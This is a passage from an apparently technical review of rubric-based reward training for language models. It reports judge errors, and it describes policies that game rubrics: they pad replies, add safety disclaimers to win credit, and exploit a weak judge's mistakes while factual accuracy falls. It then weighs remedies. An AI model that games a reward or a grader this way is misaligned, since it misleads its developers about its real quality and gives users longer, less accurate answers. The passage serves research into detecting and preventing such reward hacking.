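GPT-4o-mini wrongly approved only about 10% of all items on the untrained model's medical replies. Training raised the share of wrong credits far above that, partly because most new credits will be mistakes once real progress stops, even if the policy isn't moving towards them. The panel's average score for the medical replies rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by update 250, then slipped to 0.36. But GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising until near the end, and the policy also got worse on HealthBench, an outside test made of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at update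 200, then fell to 0.277 at update 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

The credits that the panel rejected in the GPT-OSS-120B runs are harder to interpret, because some of them may have been correct. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with human experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did.

They sorted 53,447 rejected credits by the kind of mistake. The workbook supplies an example of each:

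- In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole. If an item says that the agent must convert the amounts to euros and record the exchange rate, the judge passes an agent that only converts them. Missing one half of a two-part requirement accounts for almost all of this group.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something implied but not stated, or a claim without its required explanation. An item might require the agent to report which rows it deleted and why, and the judge passes a list without reasons.
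- In 29.4%, the judge accepted something on the right topic that didn't meet the specific requirement, such as a general remark about dates when the item asks for the format used.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same and stayed stable during training. Splitting two-part items should remove many errors of the most common type, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

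### The policy collects the easy items

GRPO gets no signal from an item when every reply in a group meets it or none does. *RuACT* (2026) measured how often this happened while Qwen3-4B trained on medical questions. Across 122,768 pairings of an item with a group of replies, no reply met the item in 25% of cases and every reply met it in 36%, so 61% gave no signal. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) found that between 52% and 81% of items got the same verdict throughout a group, depending on the model and the questions.

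Easy items also stop distinguishing between replies as training proceeds. *RARE* (2026) found that a growing number of its initial items had at some point been met by all eight rollouts, and that this number rose faster late in training. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), when all the replies in a group had equal scores, they had almost always met every item rather than none.

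These counts show where the learning signal is missing, but agents normally learn easy items before hard ones. The damage comes when the total score pushes the policy away from a hard item it has just discovered, which *CriPO* (2026) calls suppression. Suppose seven rollouts on the workbook complete the same three easy steps. The eighth removes the duplicates and repairs the category formula, the hardest step, but does nothing else. The scores are seven 3s and a 2, with a mean of 2.875 and a standard deviation of 0.33. The eighth rollout gets a normalized advantage of −2.65, so training makes the formula repair less likely.

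Mahmoud and colleagues measured completion by type of item, before and after training on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B:

| Type of item | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists several things | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
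| Has a suitable style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something forbidden | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Safety disclaimers carry 8.4% of the scoring weight but produced about 22% of the total gain. Specific facts carry half the weight, but the trained model still missed two thirds of them. Items that reward adding something carry 90% of the weight, and the replies nearly tripled in length.

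The main problem here was the rubric rather than the judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78% without it. After training, the model's ratings for completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6 out of 7, while factual correctness fell from 4.9 to 4.0 and conciseness from 5.7 to 2.8. For these ratings, the judges were instructed to score a long reply with several errors below a short accurate one, which probably widened the gap. The overall rating fell by 1.02 points here, compared with only 0.24 on HealthBench questions.

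### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The evidence is clearest for using a stronger judge. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B cut the loss of overall quality by more than half in both fields and prevented the late decline on HealthBench, though each result comes from one training run. A stronger judge can't make up for penalties missing from the rubric. Developers can also look for weak rubric items before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) does this by removing the required evidence from a reply and checking whether the judge still gives credit.

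*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) limits how far a judge's mistakes spread by adding rubric scores to individual steps after calculating the ordinary advantage, so errors in those scores don't shift the baseline for the whole group. It reports that this removes the incentive for a policy to keep correcting itself in loops. A step that the judge overrates would still get a positive score, so the method seems better at containing errors than at keeping the policy from learning them.

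Rewarding each item only once stops loops such as picking up the apple repeatedly, but it doesn't prevent the other distortions. The rubrics of Mahmoud and colleagues already let each reply earn an item only once, and their policy still learned to exploit the judge's errors and pad its answers. If the number of items has no limit, their total reward can also exceed the reward for success. *3SPO* (2026) gives an agent 0.5 for success and up to 0.5 for each state that is new to the rollout, with less for states that training has visited more often. Ten new states that training has rarely seen could therefore earn close to 5.

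Keeping the outcome in the reward matters more when a program can check whether the agent succeeded. BEACON's agent got much worse without the outcome reward, and the decline in Liu and colleagues' WebShop experiment also occurred without it. Liu and colleagues didn't train on turn scores and the outcome together, so their experiment can't show whether a bonus for success would have prevented the decline. The bonus must also be large enough to make the bold policy worth more than the cautious one. Programs usually can't check whether a medical answer or long report succeeded, so they can't supply this bonus.

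Withdrawing partial credit late in training has mixed results. *Planner-R1* (2025) moves from detailed scores to rewarding only plans that pass every check. A similar staged reward on TravelPlanner did not consistently perform best. Switching from pass rates to a binary reward was decisive on the Manufactoria puzzles but made almost no difference on programming contests. RSPO in effect withdraws the partial scores in every cycle and has the most consistent gains.

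Removing partial credit is risky if the policy still can't learn from the outcome. In *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026), which trained multi-turn agents, a binary reward left the policy worse than the untrained model in four of five training runs. A graded reward, shared equally by all turns, improved the policy in four of five runs, and official success was 5.2 points higher. Rounding the graded reward to 0, 0.5 or 1 kept 96% of its advantage, so developers may not need finely graded scores.

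It may be possible to tell when to withdraw the credit, or stop training, without a stronger judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write replies with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those replies became without the rubric. This gap narrowed while the policy was actually improving. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 updates of the panel's highest score, whereas the training judge's score peaked near the end.

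A developer can revise the rubric when some of its items no longer separate rollouts. In a paired comparison in *RARE*, training with a revised rubric led training with the old one by 0.12 points after five updates and 0.79 after twenty. Yazdani and colleagues instead estimate how hard each item is and how well it distinguishes good replies from poor ones, as designers of school tests do. Their reward is the level of quality that best explains a reply's pattern of passes and failures. With Qwen3.5-4B, this beat the usual weighted sum by 2.8 to 5.6 points on all but the easiest medical and science items, and the replies were shorter. With two other models, the average score over all items changed by 0.2 points or less. Each condition had a single training run.
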